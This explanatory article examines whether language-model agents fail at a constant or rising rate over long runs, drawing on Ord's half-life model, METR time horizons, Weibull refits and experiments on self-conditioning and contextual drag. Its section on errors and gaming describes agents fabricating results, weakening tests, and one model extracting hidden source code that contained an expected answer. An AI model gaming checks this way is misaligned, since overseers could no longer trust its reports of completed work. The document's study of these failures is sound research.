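# Constant versus rising failure hazard in long language-model agent runs

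## Hazard, survival curves and what counts as a step

A language-model agent combines a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, with tools such as a command line or a web browser. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, the result is added to the text the model reads next (its context), and the cycle repeats until the agent stops. A job may take anywhere from a handful of these turns to several hundred. Agents fail more often at long jobs than at short ones, and researchers have two competing explanations. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Toby Ord, 2025) proposes that an agent's chance of going wrong stays roughly constant throughout a task, so long tasks fail more often only because they offer more opportunities to fail. Other researchers have found that models make more errors once their context contains their own earlier errors,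 an effect they call self-conditioning, which suggests that the chance grows as a run goes on. The answer affects how far people should trust the last hour of an agent's work, and whether they should expect an agent to be more likely to make up a result or weaken a test it cannot pass late in a run than early in one.

### Hazard and survival

Both accounts borrow their terms from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last before some event: patients before a relapse, machine parts before they break. The hazard is the chance that the event happens at the next step, given that it has not happened yet. The survival curve shows the share of runs that have not yet failed, plotted against length. If the hazards at successive steps are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the share that survives n steps is a product:

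S(n) = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₙ)

It is easy to forget that hazard is the probability of failure at a step given that the run has not already failed. If a thousand runs have a hazard of 1% at every step, ten fail at the first step. Only about 370 reach the hundredth step, so fewer than four fail there. The number of failures per step drops by more than half while the hazard stays constant. A chart of when runs fail is therefore of little use for judging the hazard until one divides the failures at each step by the number of runs still at risk.

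When the hazard is constant and time runs continuously, the product becomes the exponential curve:

S(t) = exp(−λt)

If the hazard is a constant λ, the survival curve is exponential and the half-life, the length at which half the runs succeed, is ln 2 / λ, or about 0.69/λ. A hazard of 1% per minute gives a half-life of about 69 minutes, with a quarter of runs surviving to 139 minutes and an eighth to 208. Doubling the length squares the chance of success. The exponential is the only continuous survival curve that is memoryless, meaning that an agent that has worked correctly for three hours is as likely to fail in the next hour as it was in the first. Ord points out that the half-life is therefore the median remaining life from any starting point, as it is for a radioactive atom.

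To describe a hazard that changes, statisticians often use the Weibull curve, which adds one parameter:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The scale s sets how long runs last (about 37% survive to length s), and the shape k sets whether the hazard rises, falls or stays constant. The hazard at length t is (k/s)(t/s)^(k−1), so each doubling of t multiplies it by 2^(k−1). At k = 1 the hazard is constant and the survival curve is exponential. Below 1 the hazard falls as the run goes on, perhaps because the main risk is misreading the instructions at the start. Above 1 the hazard rises, as it would if small mistakes accumulated and made later ones more likely. At k = 2, an agent still running after two hours is twice as likely to fail in the next minute as one still running after one hour.

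The table gives the share of runs that survive under three shapes, with the scale chosen so that half survive one hour in each case.

| Length | k = 0.5 (falling hazard) | k = 1 (constant) | k = 2 (rising) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 71% | 84% | 96% |
| 30 minutes | 61% | 71% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 38% | 25% | 6% |
| 4 hours | 25% | 6% | under 0.01% |

Survival under a rising hazard is higher than under a constant one up to the one-hour midpoint and much lower after it. All three curves agree at one hour, so they cannot be distinguished by the success rate at a single length. Distinguishing them also requires a measure of spread, such as the length at which 80% of runs survive, which is 6 minutes under the falling hazard, 19 under the constant one and 34 under the rising one. A Weibull hazard can move in only one direction, so none of these curves fits an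 agent whose failure rate starts high, drops and then rises again.

### How METR makes a time horizon

The success rates behind the half-life model come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by the time a skilled human takes to do the task.

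METR assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. Another is to write a program that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes), and one of the long ones is to rewrite a trading simulator to run about thirty times faster (eight hours). METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks, and defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. It estimated the length of the 21 tasks for which it had no usable time.

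Each agent then made about eight runs at every task. Automatic scorers graded the runs, and Kwa and colleagues reduced each grade to success or failure; where a task gives a continuous score, they put the cut-off at a level that represents human performance. To these outcomes they fitted a logistic curve, the S-shaped function with which psychometricians relate a test-taker's chance of a right answer to the difficulty of the question:

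p(success) = σ(β · (log H − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and the fit estimates H, the agent's 50% horizon, and β, the steepness of the decline. When t equals H, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so the success rate is 50%. With natural logarithms, the odds of success are (H/t)^β. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is H divided by 4^(1/β), or a quarter of H if β is 1. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which puts β between about 0.8 and 1.

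This procedure does not assume a hazard. A survival curve in medicine shows how many patients in a single group remain over time. METR's curve compares different tasks, each with its own set of runs. Ord takes the further step of treating the decline in success from short tasks to long ones as a survival curve, which needs its own justification. One can also fit a Weibull curve to METR's success rates. Here κ denotes the shape of that curve, and k denotes the shape of the hazard inside runs at a single task.

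METR has warned since May 2026 on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite then in use. On 20 November 2026 it published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds tasks that should take humans far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

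When METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January, 31 of them ran to eight hours or more, but METR had timed humans on only five of those and used estimates for the rest. A constant and a rising hazard would differ most for strong agents on these long tasks, where the human times are least reliable.

### Three clocks

A hazard is the chance of failure per unit of something, and researchers in this debate use at least three units: human minutes, steps, and tokens or elapsed time. These units do not convert into one another at a fixed rate.

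METR assigns human minutes to a task as a whole, so they measure the task's size and not an agent's progress through a run. A two-hour horizon does not show that an agent can work for two hours. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, in large part because they take fewer actions and often write in one go code that a person would build up by trial. Human minutes also depend on who is timed. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some of METR's own software issues, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain the code. Using contractors' times instead of maintainers' times would lower the hazard per human minute by the same factor, even though the agent had not changed.

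An extra minute of human time does not add the same difficulty at every task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Their curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Taken at face value, this means that success hardly falls between a two-minute task and a half-hour one, so the hazard per human minute, estimated across tasks, would be close to zero in that range and clearly above zero beyond it. This increase may reflect a different kind of task rather than a change within the runs. Differences between fields are even larger. METR (2026), in a note on the measure's limits, reports that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times lower than those for software and research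 tasks.

The human times are also noisy. METR (2026) judged in March that correcting for this noise might lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, but could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. It expected the same correction to raise 80% horizons, perhaps by a fifth. If so, the noise makes success rates appear to fall more gradually with task length than they do. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a later reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, took account of failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, and found horizons 28 to 47% longer. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variant, so the trend over the years is more certain than any agent's position on the human-time axis.

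Steps measure progress within one run. A step is usually one action and its result. Self-conditioning would operate over steps, since each one adds to what the model reads. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) remarks that agents seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. That claim is about steps, but the paper's evidence is measured in the minutes humans take to do the tasks. Steps also vary in size, as one may list the files in a folder and the next may write a whole program.

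A run's length can be measured in tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, or in elapsed time. METR does not report elapsed time because it varies so much with the provider and the set-up. Both measures matter because evaluators cap them. A run that reaches its token limit counts as a failure even if every step up to then was sound. When hazard is plotted against tokens, such runs produce a spike that is unrelated to the agent's reliability. METR checks whether each model had a sufficient token budget.

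The shape of the hazard can depend on whether it is measured per step, per token or per unit of human time, so a claim that it is constant or rising has a definite meaning only if the unit is stated. Suppose an agent has a constant 1% chance of failing at each step, and its later steps use four times as many tokens as its early ones. Its hazard per token then falls to a quarter of its initial value over the run. Or suppose the number of steps grows with the square root of human time, so that a four-hour task takes twice as many steps as a one-hour task. The survival curve against human time is then exp(−c√t), with c a constant, which is a Weibull curve with κ = 0.5. Success rates across tasks would suggest a falling hazard even though the hazard per step is constant.

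### Errors, failures and gaming

The hazard also depends on whether the event is an error or a failure. An error is a single wrong step, such as a misread log or a command run in the wrong folder, which the agent may still repair. A failure is a run that ends without solving its task. Recovery means solving the task despite an earlier error. The hazard of failure is approximately the hazard of error times the chance that the agent never repairs the error. An agent that errs at 5% of its steps and repairs four errors in five has a failure hazard of 1% per step. If its error rate doubled late in the run but it then repaired nine errors in ten, the failure hazard would still be 1%, so more frequent errors do not by themselves show that failures are becoming more frequent.

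Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4 repeated an action that did not work in 12 of its failures, compared with 2 for o1. But o1 abandoned the task too early in 16, compared with 8 for GPT-4. Repeating a failed action is an error without recovery, whereas giving up can end a run in which no earlier step was wrong. The samples are small and o1's failures came from harder tasks, so the counts are better evidence of the variety of failures than of any trend.

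Gaming means satisfying a check without doing the work it is meant to verify. Its two main forms here are fabrication, in which the agent reports or writes in a result it did not obtain, and test-weakening, in which it edits, skips or special-cases a test so that the test passes. An agent can game a check without having made an error, and gaming can turn a run that would have failed into one that the scorer passes. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) used a related category, "cheating", which covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up, and said that the resulting time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts. Counting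 gamed runs as successes raises the survival curve, while counting them as failures combines gaming and ordinary failure in one total.

Measuring the hazard within runs also requires a convention for dating failures. An agent may adopt a wrong assumption at step 5 and build on it until step 200, when the scorer rejects the result. The failure could be dated to step 5, to step 200 or to the last point where the agent could still have turned back. Time-horizon data do not require this choice, because they record only whether a run succeeded, not when it went wrong. But agents with different hazards can have nearly the same success rate, as three hypothetical agents on a 100-step task show. The first has a 1% chance of failing at every step. The second cannot fail in the first 50 steps and has a 2% chance of failing at each step after that. The third has a 2% chance of failing at each of the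 first 50 steps and cannot fail afterward. Their hazards are constant, rising and falling, respectively, yet all three succeed in between 36% and 37% of their runs.

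## The case for a constant hazard

An agent may usually finish tasks that take a human eight hours but usually fail at tasks that take sixteen. Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford University, explained this pattern in time horizons by treating the longer task as two eight-hour tasks in a row, both of which the agent has to complete. If it has an even chance of completing Monday's work and an even chance of completing Tuesday's, it completes both only a quarter of the time.

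### From a chain of subtasks to a half-life

Ord pictures a task as a chain of equal subtasks. The agent must succeed at every one of them, and its chance of succeeding at each is the same, r, regardless of what came before. Its chance of completing a task with N subtasks is therefore r^N, which falls exponentially as N grows. A task twice as long has 2N subtasks, and

r^(2N) = (r^N)²

which is why doubling the length squares the success probability.

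The hazard is constant because Ord assumes that every subtask must succeed and that each has the same chance of success. The first assumption only makes the overall success rate a product of the subtasks' chances, and if those chances differ, the product can decline in almost any pattern. If an agent became less reliable as it went on, for example, doubling the length of the task would reduce its success rate to less than the square of the original rate.

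The argument requires only that the chance of success depend on the total time a human would need, however the work is divided, so it can apply to real tasks, which do not split into equal pieces. One 60-minute task should be as hard to complete as six 10-minute tasks, or as a 20-minute task plus forty 1-minute tasks. If S(t) is the chance of success on work that would take a human time t, then S(a + b) = S(a) × S(b) for any two lengths a and b, which is the memoryless property of the exponential.

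The same assumption fixes the relation between time horizons at different success rates. Let T_p be the length of task at which the agent succeeds with probability p. With a constant hazard λ, exp(−λT_p) = p, so T_p = −ln(p)/λ. Dividing the horizon for p by the horizon for another probability q removes λ:

T_p / T_q = ln(p) / ln(q)

With a constant hazard, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.223/0.693, or 0.32. As a rough check, three stretches of work that each have an 80% chance of success have a 0.8³, or 51%, chance of all succeeding, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. By the same formula, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about a seventieth, and the 99.9% horizon about a seven-hundredth.

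Ord combined these ratios with METR's finding that horizons had been doubling about every seven months. On that trend, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about one year after the 50% horizon does, the 90% horizon about two years after, and the 99% horizon about four years after. Each further nine of reliability adds about two more years. The delays would shrink in proportion if horizons doubled faster.

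### What two models' horizons imply

The best model in Ord's data was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. A constant hazard implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR estimated 15. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is therefore 0.25 instead of 0.32, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

A ratio of this kind can be converted into a curve shape. On a Weibull curve the 80% horizon is 0.32^(1/κ) times the 50% horizon, which gives

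κ = ln(0.32) / ln(T₈₀/T₅₀)

A ratio of 0.25 corresponds to κ of about 0.82, a little below the value of 1 that goes with a constant hazard.

Claude Opus 4.5, a later Anthropic model, is much further from the prediction. On the original task suite, METR estimated its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. A constant hazard would imply an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.09, and κ is about 0.48.

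This apparently strong evidence against a constant hazard rests on a fragile estimate. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Holding the 80% horizon at 27 minutes gives a κ of 0.81 at the bottom of that interval and 0.30 at the top. In practice the two horizons would move together, because METR reads both off one fitted two-parameter curve. Changes in an agent's results on very hard tasks can therefore shift its 80% horizon, even if its results on tasks near that length stay the same.

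METR's fitting procedure also had an error. Until March 2026, it included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow, as METR explained that month. The penalty generally lowered 80% horizons and, for strong models, raised 50% horizons. Both effects reduce the κ calculated from the two horizons.

Failures on easy tasks matter even more. METR's logistic curve implies near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few unexpected failures there make the fitted slope shallower. When METR changed every Claude Opus 4.6 failure on tasks that take a person under 15 minutes into a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. By the formula above, κ rises from about 0.49 to at least 0.75. Failures on these short tasks therefore accounted for roughly half of κ's distance from 1, and such tasks are a poor guide to how an agent performs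 late in a long job.

### Reasons to start from this model

Ord's main argument for the constant hazard was simplicity. METR's logistic curve has two parameters for each agent, a horizon and a slope, whereas the exponential has only the half-life. Ord drew exponential curves over METR's charts for six agents. They fitted some agents better than METR's curves did and others worse. He judged the two roughly equal overall and preferred the exponential, on the grounds that a simpler model is more likely to be true before any data are considered. He gave no statistical measure of fit and left a formal comparison for future work.

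*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which compares the same two kinds of curve on a set of mathematical programming problems, also notes that the logistic is more flexible because it has an extra parameter per model. It cites a result from MATH², a benchmark whose problems each combine several mathematical skills. Models solved these problems at rates close to the product of their success rates on the separate skills. This supports the idea that the chance of completing a task is the product of the chances of meeting each of its requirements. It is not evidence about whether the chance of failure stays constant over a run, because the skills in a mathematics problem don't occur in a fixed order and need not be equally hard.

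Ord also cited the similar growth of time horizons at different success rates. Kwa and colleagues found that 50% horizons doubled every 207 days and 80% horizons every 204. If the hazard is constant within a run and halves about every seven months as models improve, horizons at every success rate double at that pace. But equal growth is only limited evidence for a constant hazard, since any survival curve that keeps its shape while stretching along the time axis produces it.

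In the web version of his essay, Ord acknowledged this and added that dividing the hazard by some factor at every point always multiplies every horizon by that same factor. This is exact only for a constant hazard. On a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6, halving the hazard everywhere multiplies every horizon by 2^(1/0.6), or about 3.2, and horizons would double if the hazard at each length fell by only about a third. The matching doubling times therefore suggest that the shape of the curve has changed little as models improved, but they do not show what that shape is.

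The constant-hazard model is useful even if it is only approximately true, because departures from it can be informative. Ord proposed it partly as a baseline for detecting such departures, and remarked that a complete lack of memory would be surprising in a system that reasons.

### Recovery and the human curve

Ord tentatively concluded from the apparent fit that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes, because a single failed subtask seems to make the whole task fail.

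This conclusion does not necessarily follow, because a "failed subtask" in Ord's chain can only mean one that the agent never corrects, and the success rates do not measure how many other failures it corrected.

METR's own material gives reasons to doubt that recovery from mistakes was uniformly poor. Kwa and colleagues note that very few of their tasks penalize a single mistake. They also had contractors read transcripts from task families on which newer models did much better, and found that the newer models were better at correcting themselves. In one debugging task, GPT-4 Turbo introduced a stray backslash into a Python file and gave up after many attempts to fix it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet put its code in the wrong place, then caused indentation errors and duplicated methods while trying to fix this, but succeeded by rewriting the file from scratch. Under a strict reading of the chain, misplacing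 the code would have ended the run.

Ord found that a constant hazard may fit the people METR timed less well than it fits the agents. The people succeeded at about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. With a constant hazard, their success rate would fall to 25% at 3 hours, 12.5% at 6 hours and about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20% at 12 hours. A Weibull curve through the human success rates at 1.5 and 12 hours has κ of at most about 0.41. Humans may be better at going back and fixing failed subtasks. If so, current agents have a specific weakness that further research might identify.

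Another explanation Ord offered is that the human curve pools people of different ability. Even if each person had a constant hazard, the weaker ones would account for fewer and fewer of the successes as tasks got longer, and the pooled curve would decline more slowly than an exponential. Kwa and colleagues also consider the human horizon of about 1.5 hours artificially low, because their pay scheme encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. The human comparison therefore reflects persistence and pay as well as skill at correcting errors.

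Ord claimed only that the hazard seemed roughly constant and that the data did not yet justify a more complicated account. He limited the claim to METR's suite, in which software grades every task, no task involves other agents and few resources are scarce. He left open whether the pattern holds elsewhere. In a footnote, he also warned that tasks may differ in their hazard per human minute. If they do, the success rate across the whole suite could decline more slowly than an exponential even if the hazard within each task is constant.

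### Hamilton's refit and Ord's change of mind

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton did a more formal analysis by fitting Weibull curves to METR's data, and found κ below 1 for every model. Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Hamilton's values were between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for humans.

Ord withdrew the constant-hazard claim on 4 February in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluding that agents' hazard rates probably fall as a task proceeds. He added a notice saying so to his original essay. He changed his mind because the Weibull curve's κ was significantly below 1 for every model. The curve's better fit had not persuaded him, since the Weibull includes the exponential as a special case and so can never fit worse.

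That agreement is weaker evidence than the number of models suggests, because their results are not fully independent. All the models attempted tasks from the same suite, and Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different models could complete. A feature of the suite that flattens one model's curve, such as a few short tasks that agents often fail for incidental reasons, is likely to flatten the others too. Zhao also shows that a mixture of tasks with different constant hazards can produce a curve with κ below 1, so such a curve does not establish that the hazard falls within a run.

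However, the refit considerably changes the predicted success rates across tasks, lowering them for short tasks and raising them for long ones relative to the half-life model. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of one hour. With κ at 0.6, it succeeds at 74% of 15-minute tasks, compared with 84% under a constant hazard, and at 20% of four-hour tasks, compared with 6%. Its 99% horizon drops from 52 seconds to about three.

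Hamilton's estimates of κ changed little as models improved over the years. Ord put most of them near 0.6 and attributed the growth in horizons to the Weibull curve's other parameter, its scale. This agrees with the nearly equal doubling times of the 50% and 80% horizons. It also means that κ has stayed higher for agents than for humans. If an agent and a group of humans had the same 50% horizon, the humans' lower κ would make them succeed more often on very long tasks and less often on very short ones.

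Ord had predicted that Claude Opus 4.5 would have a κ close to the human value, because its 50% horizon was long but its 80% horizon was ordinary. Hamilton's estimate instead put its κ near those of other agents and its scale near that of humans, which Ord said puzzled him. He suggested that the small amount of data may be the reason. METR's penalty term could also explain the result, because it exaggerated the gap between the two horizons in METR's published figures but would not have affected a Weibull curve that Hamilton fitted separately.

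### Where equally good curves part

Rejecting the exponential does not settle what should replace it. METR's logistic curve, which becomes a log-logistic survival curve when plotted against ordinary time, also has two parameters and can decline slowly at long task lengths. Ord reports that the two fitted about equally well in Hamilton's comparison, with the log-logistic slightly ahead.

METR reached a similar result in March 2026 by testing each kind of curve on data it had not been fitted to. For each model, METR left out each family of similar tasks in turn, fitted the curve to the rest, and compared the curve's predictions with the model's actual success rates on the missing family. The Weibull and most versions of the logistic had similar errors. The most accurate was a logistic with one slope shared by all models, so that only the horizon differed between them. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed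 that sharing the slope helps, finding that it beat METR's standard fit on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy.

This partly supports Ord's preference for one parameter per agent, because estimating a separate shape for each model seems to add more noise than information. But METR estimated the common slope from the data, whereas the half-life model fixes the shape at κ = 1 in advance, and METR did not include the plain exponential among its alternatives.

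Curves that agree in the middle can still differ widely at the ends. In the table below, all three curves have a 50% horizon of one hour. The Weibull and log-logistic curves also share an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, close to the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| | Constant hazard | Weibull (κ = 0.82) | Log-logistic (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 19 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 90% horizon | 9 minutes | 6 minutes | 7 minutes |
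| 99% horizon | 52 seconds | 20 seconds | 36 seconds |
| 99.9% horizon | 5 seconds | 1 second | 4 seconds |
| Success rate on 4-hour tasks | 6% | 12% | 20% |
| Success rate on 8-hour tasks | 0.4% | 2% | 11% |

When the two curves are fitted to data separately, they need not match at 80% either, so the gap at high reliability can be much wider. Ord gives an example where the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long on the Weibull curve as on the log-logistic. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain.

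METR does not think its data can support such estimates. It says that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, and its whole suite has only 228. Far less than 1% of the tasks could be faulty. If broken or unfair tasks limited even a perfect agent to a 98% success rate, its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

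## The case for a rising hazard

Most of the evidence for a rising hazard comes from artificial tasks that are simple enough for researchers to score every step and control what the model has already written. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that requires only looking up numbers and adding them.

### A running sum

The model first reads a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn it receives one word, looks up the number and reports the new running total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct totals are 88 and 57. Each word determines the next step and the dictionary contains all the knowledge the model needs, so a wrong total can only be a mistake in execution, Sinha and colleagues' term for carrying out the plan.

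Seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, had to do the task without writing out any working. All but the two smallest were almost always right at the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only add two of them. Most of their errors came from having to update the total while also looking up the next number.

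A constant error rate of 4.5% per turn would produce a success rate below 50% within 15 turns, so that result alone does not imply a rising hazard. Turn accuracy is better evidence. It measures how often the model adds the right number to its previous total, whether or not that total was correct, so one mistake does not make every later turn count as wrong. Turn accuracy still fell as the runs went on. Some models were almost perfect for 100 turns, but their accuracy also declined when Sinha and colleagues made the runs longer.

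### Rewriting the model's history

As a run gets longer, the context grows and comes to contain more of the model's own mistakes. Either change could lower turn accuracy, and in an ordinary run they happen together. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with others in the same format, chose what share of these were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

All versions of the history are the same length, so a difference at turn 100 between a clean history and one full of errors must come from the errors. Comparing turn 1 with turn 100 of a clean history shows the effect of length.

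Both effects appeared. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history increased. Length alone reduced accuracy less in larger models. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but they also became less accurate as the share of errors grew.

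Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets a model learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. Language models are trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and after a series of wrong sums that may be another wrong sum. Larger models are better at picking up such patterns, so there is little reason to expect size alone to fix the problem. Size can help with long contexts, by contrast, because difficulty with them is a lack of ability. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it directly.

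In practice, the size of the effect depends on how many errors the context contains. An agent that makes an error on 1% of its steps has made about one error by step 100, so self-conditioning would harm it less than results from histories with many errors suggest.

### How more errors affect the hazard

Self-conditioning starts only after a run contains an error, so it cannot raise the hazard of a first error. Only other causes can, such as a longer context or harder steps later in the task. Turn accuracy is an average over all runs, including those that already contain errors, so it can fall without the hazard of a first error rising.

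*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple formula for this average. Let q be the error rate at a step when everything before it is correct, and let c be the amount that each earlier error adds to the error rate. The average error rate at step t is then approximately

qₜ ≈ q + c · (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₜ₋₁)

which works out to

qₜ ≈ q(1 + c)^(t−1)

With q at 1% and c at 2 percentage points, the average error rate is 2.6% at step 50 and 7.1% at step 100. The whole increase comes from runs that have already made errors; a run with no errors so far still has a 1% chance of making one at step 100. The formula is based on intuition, and nobody has fitted its two constants to data. It also assumes that all steps are equally hard.

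Self-conditioning can raise the hazard of failure if runs often continue after an error. Suppose an agent errs at 1% of its steps, and its first error never ends the run but gives each later step a 5% chance of ending it. The failure hazard is zero at the first step, then rises to about 0.6% by step 20 and 0.9% by step 50 as more of the surviving runs carry an error. It levels off just below 1%, because failures remove the runs that carry errors about as fast as new errors create them. A Weibull curve cannot describe this pattern, because a rising Weibull hazard never levels off.

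### Models that think before answering

Many current models are reasoning models, which write out their working at length, often called thinking, before they answer. When Sinha and colleagues repeated the rewritten-history experiment on Qwen3 models with thinking turned on, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same whatever the share of errors in the history, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

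Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and may weaken the tendency to continue whatever pattern is in the context. The software also deletes the model's reasoning from earlier turns, so its reasoning starts afresh each turn. The reasoning they inspected did not refer to the model's earlier answers.

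A model that ignores its earlier totals has to add up the numbers again from the beginning, which it can do here because all the words are still in the context. An agent that has edited the wrong file cannot ignore its mistake in the same way, because its next command runs on the files as edited.

Gemma3 models still self-conditioned when they reasoned step by step in their answers, so writing out some working was not enough on its own to prevent it. This test was less clean than the others because the models stopped showing their working unless they could see it in earlier turns. Sinha and colleagues therefore had to leave the working in the history and use a program to write flawed versions of it. The result does not show whether the Qwen3 models benefited from their training or from the deletion of old working.

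Telling models to recheck the running total did not solve the problem either. It helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner and their accuracy then dropped more sharply. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Hiding older turns from non-thinking models did help, though this works only when the task does not depend on those turns.

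Models may also reason less thoroughly as their context grows. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), two reasoning models wrote shorter reasoning and checked their work less often when a problem came with a long additional input. Adding the instruction "Wait, let's check everything again" at the end of the reasoning recovered part of the lost accuracy. If the same thing happens as an agent's context fills up, its hazard could rise even if it has made no errors. However, the experiment supplied the extra text all at once and did not follow an agent through a long run.

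### Incorrect drafts

Thinking does not protect models from every kind of earlier mistake. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks. Four were sets of competition mathematics problems, and the others covered science, general knowledge, code and the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24. Each model attempted the problems from scratch and also after reading one or two incorrect solutions, with instructions to check each one before writing its own.

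Reading an incorrect draft typically lowered performance by 10 to 20%, an effect that Cheng and colleagues call contextual drag. The table gives the success rates of five of the models on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition.

| Model | From scratch | One incorrect draft | Two incorrect drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 98.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 88.1% | 86.3% |
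| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3% | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 21.3% |

These figures come from only 10 of the competition's 30 problems, with 16 attempts at each. Cheng and colleagues kept the problems on which three strong open-weight models had produced at least two correct and two incorrect solutions. A model can easily solve such a problem on one attempt and fail on another, so the drop across all 30 would probably be smaller. GPT-5 was also less robust than it appears in the table. With a single incorrect draft, its score fell by about six percentage points on each of two other competitions and rose by about one point on a third.

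Cheng and colleagues labelled the draft as incorrect and warned the models against copying its answer, but on most tasks the models were still much less accurate than when they worked from scratch.

They also looked separately at the runs in which the model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. On these runs, Nvidia's Nemotron models recovered much of their accuracy and sometimes did better than when starting from scratch, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse. A model that spots the mistake is also more likely to solve the problem, so selecting these runs favours good results and makes the poor result for GPT-OSS-20B more striking.

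A solution to the Game of 24 can be drawn as a tree of arithmetic operations, so Cheng and colleagues counted the changes needed to turn one solution into another. Solutions written after reading an incorrect draft were closer to that draft than solutions written from scratch. The drag may therefore arise because models reuse part of a draft's structure even when they reject its answer.

In the part of the study closest to a long run, GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answer. Its accuracy fell with each round, while a majority vote among independent attempts became more accurate with more attempts.

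### Whether the two results conflict

Both groups tested Qwen3 reasoning models, but they put very different things in the context. Sinha and colleagues found that earlier errors had no effect on the models, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that a single incorrect draft lowered Qwen3-32B's score by about 24 percentage points.

| | Sinha and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong in the context | Short answers to earlier turns | Full solutions to the problem the model now has to solve |
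| Where the errors come from | Researchers altered the model's answers | Open-weight models wrote the incorrect solutions |
| Instruction about the errors | None in the main test | Check each draft |
| Difficulty of the task | Adding one number | Mostly competition mathematics and other hard questions |
| Effect on reasoning models | None for Qwen3 | Large for most open-weight models, small for GPT-5 and Gemini |

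In the running sum, a thinking model can get the right total without looking at its earlier answers. In the other experiment, the prompt makes the model read the incorrect solution closely, and finding the mistake may be as hard as solving the problem. The results are therefore compatible, because thinking can stop a model from copying a general pattern of wrong answers and still leave it open to influence from a plausible but wrong attempt at the same problem.

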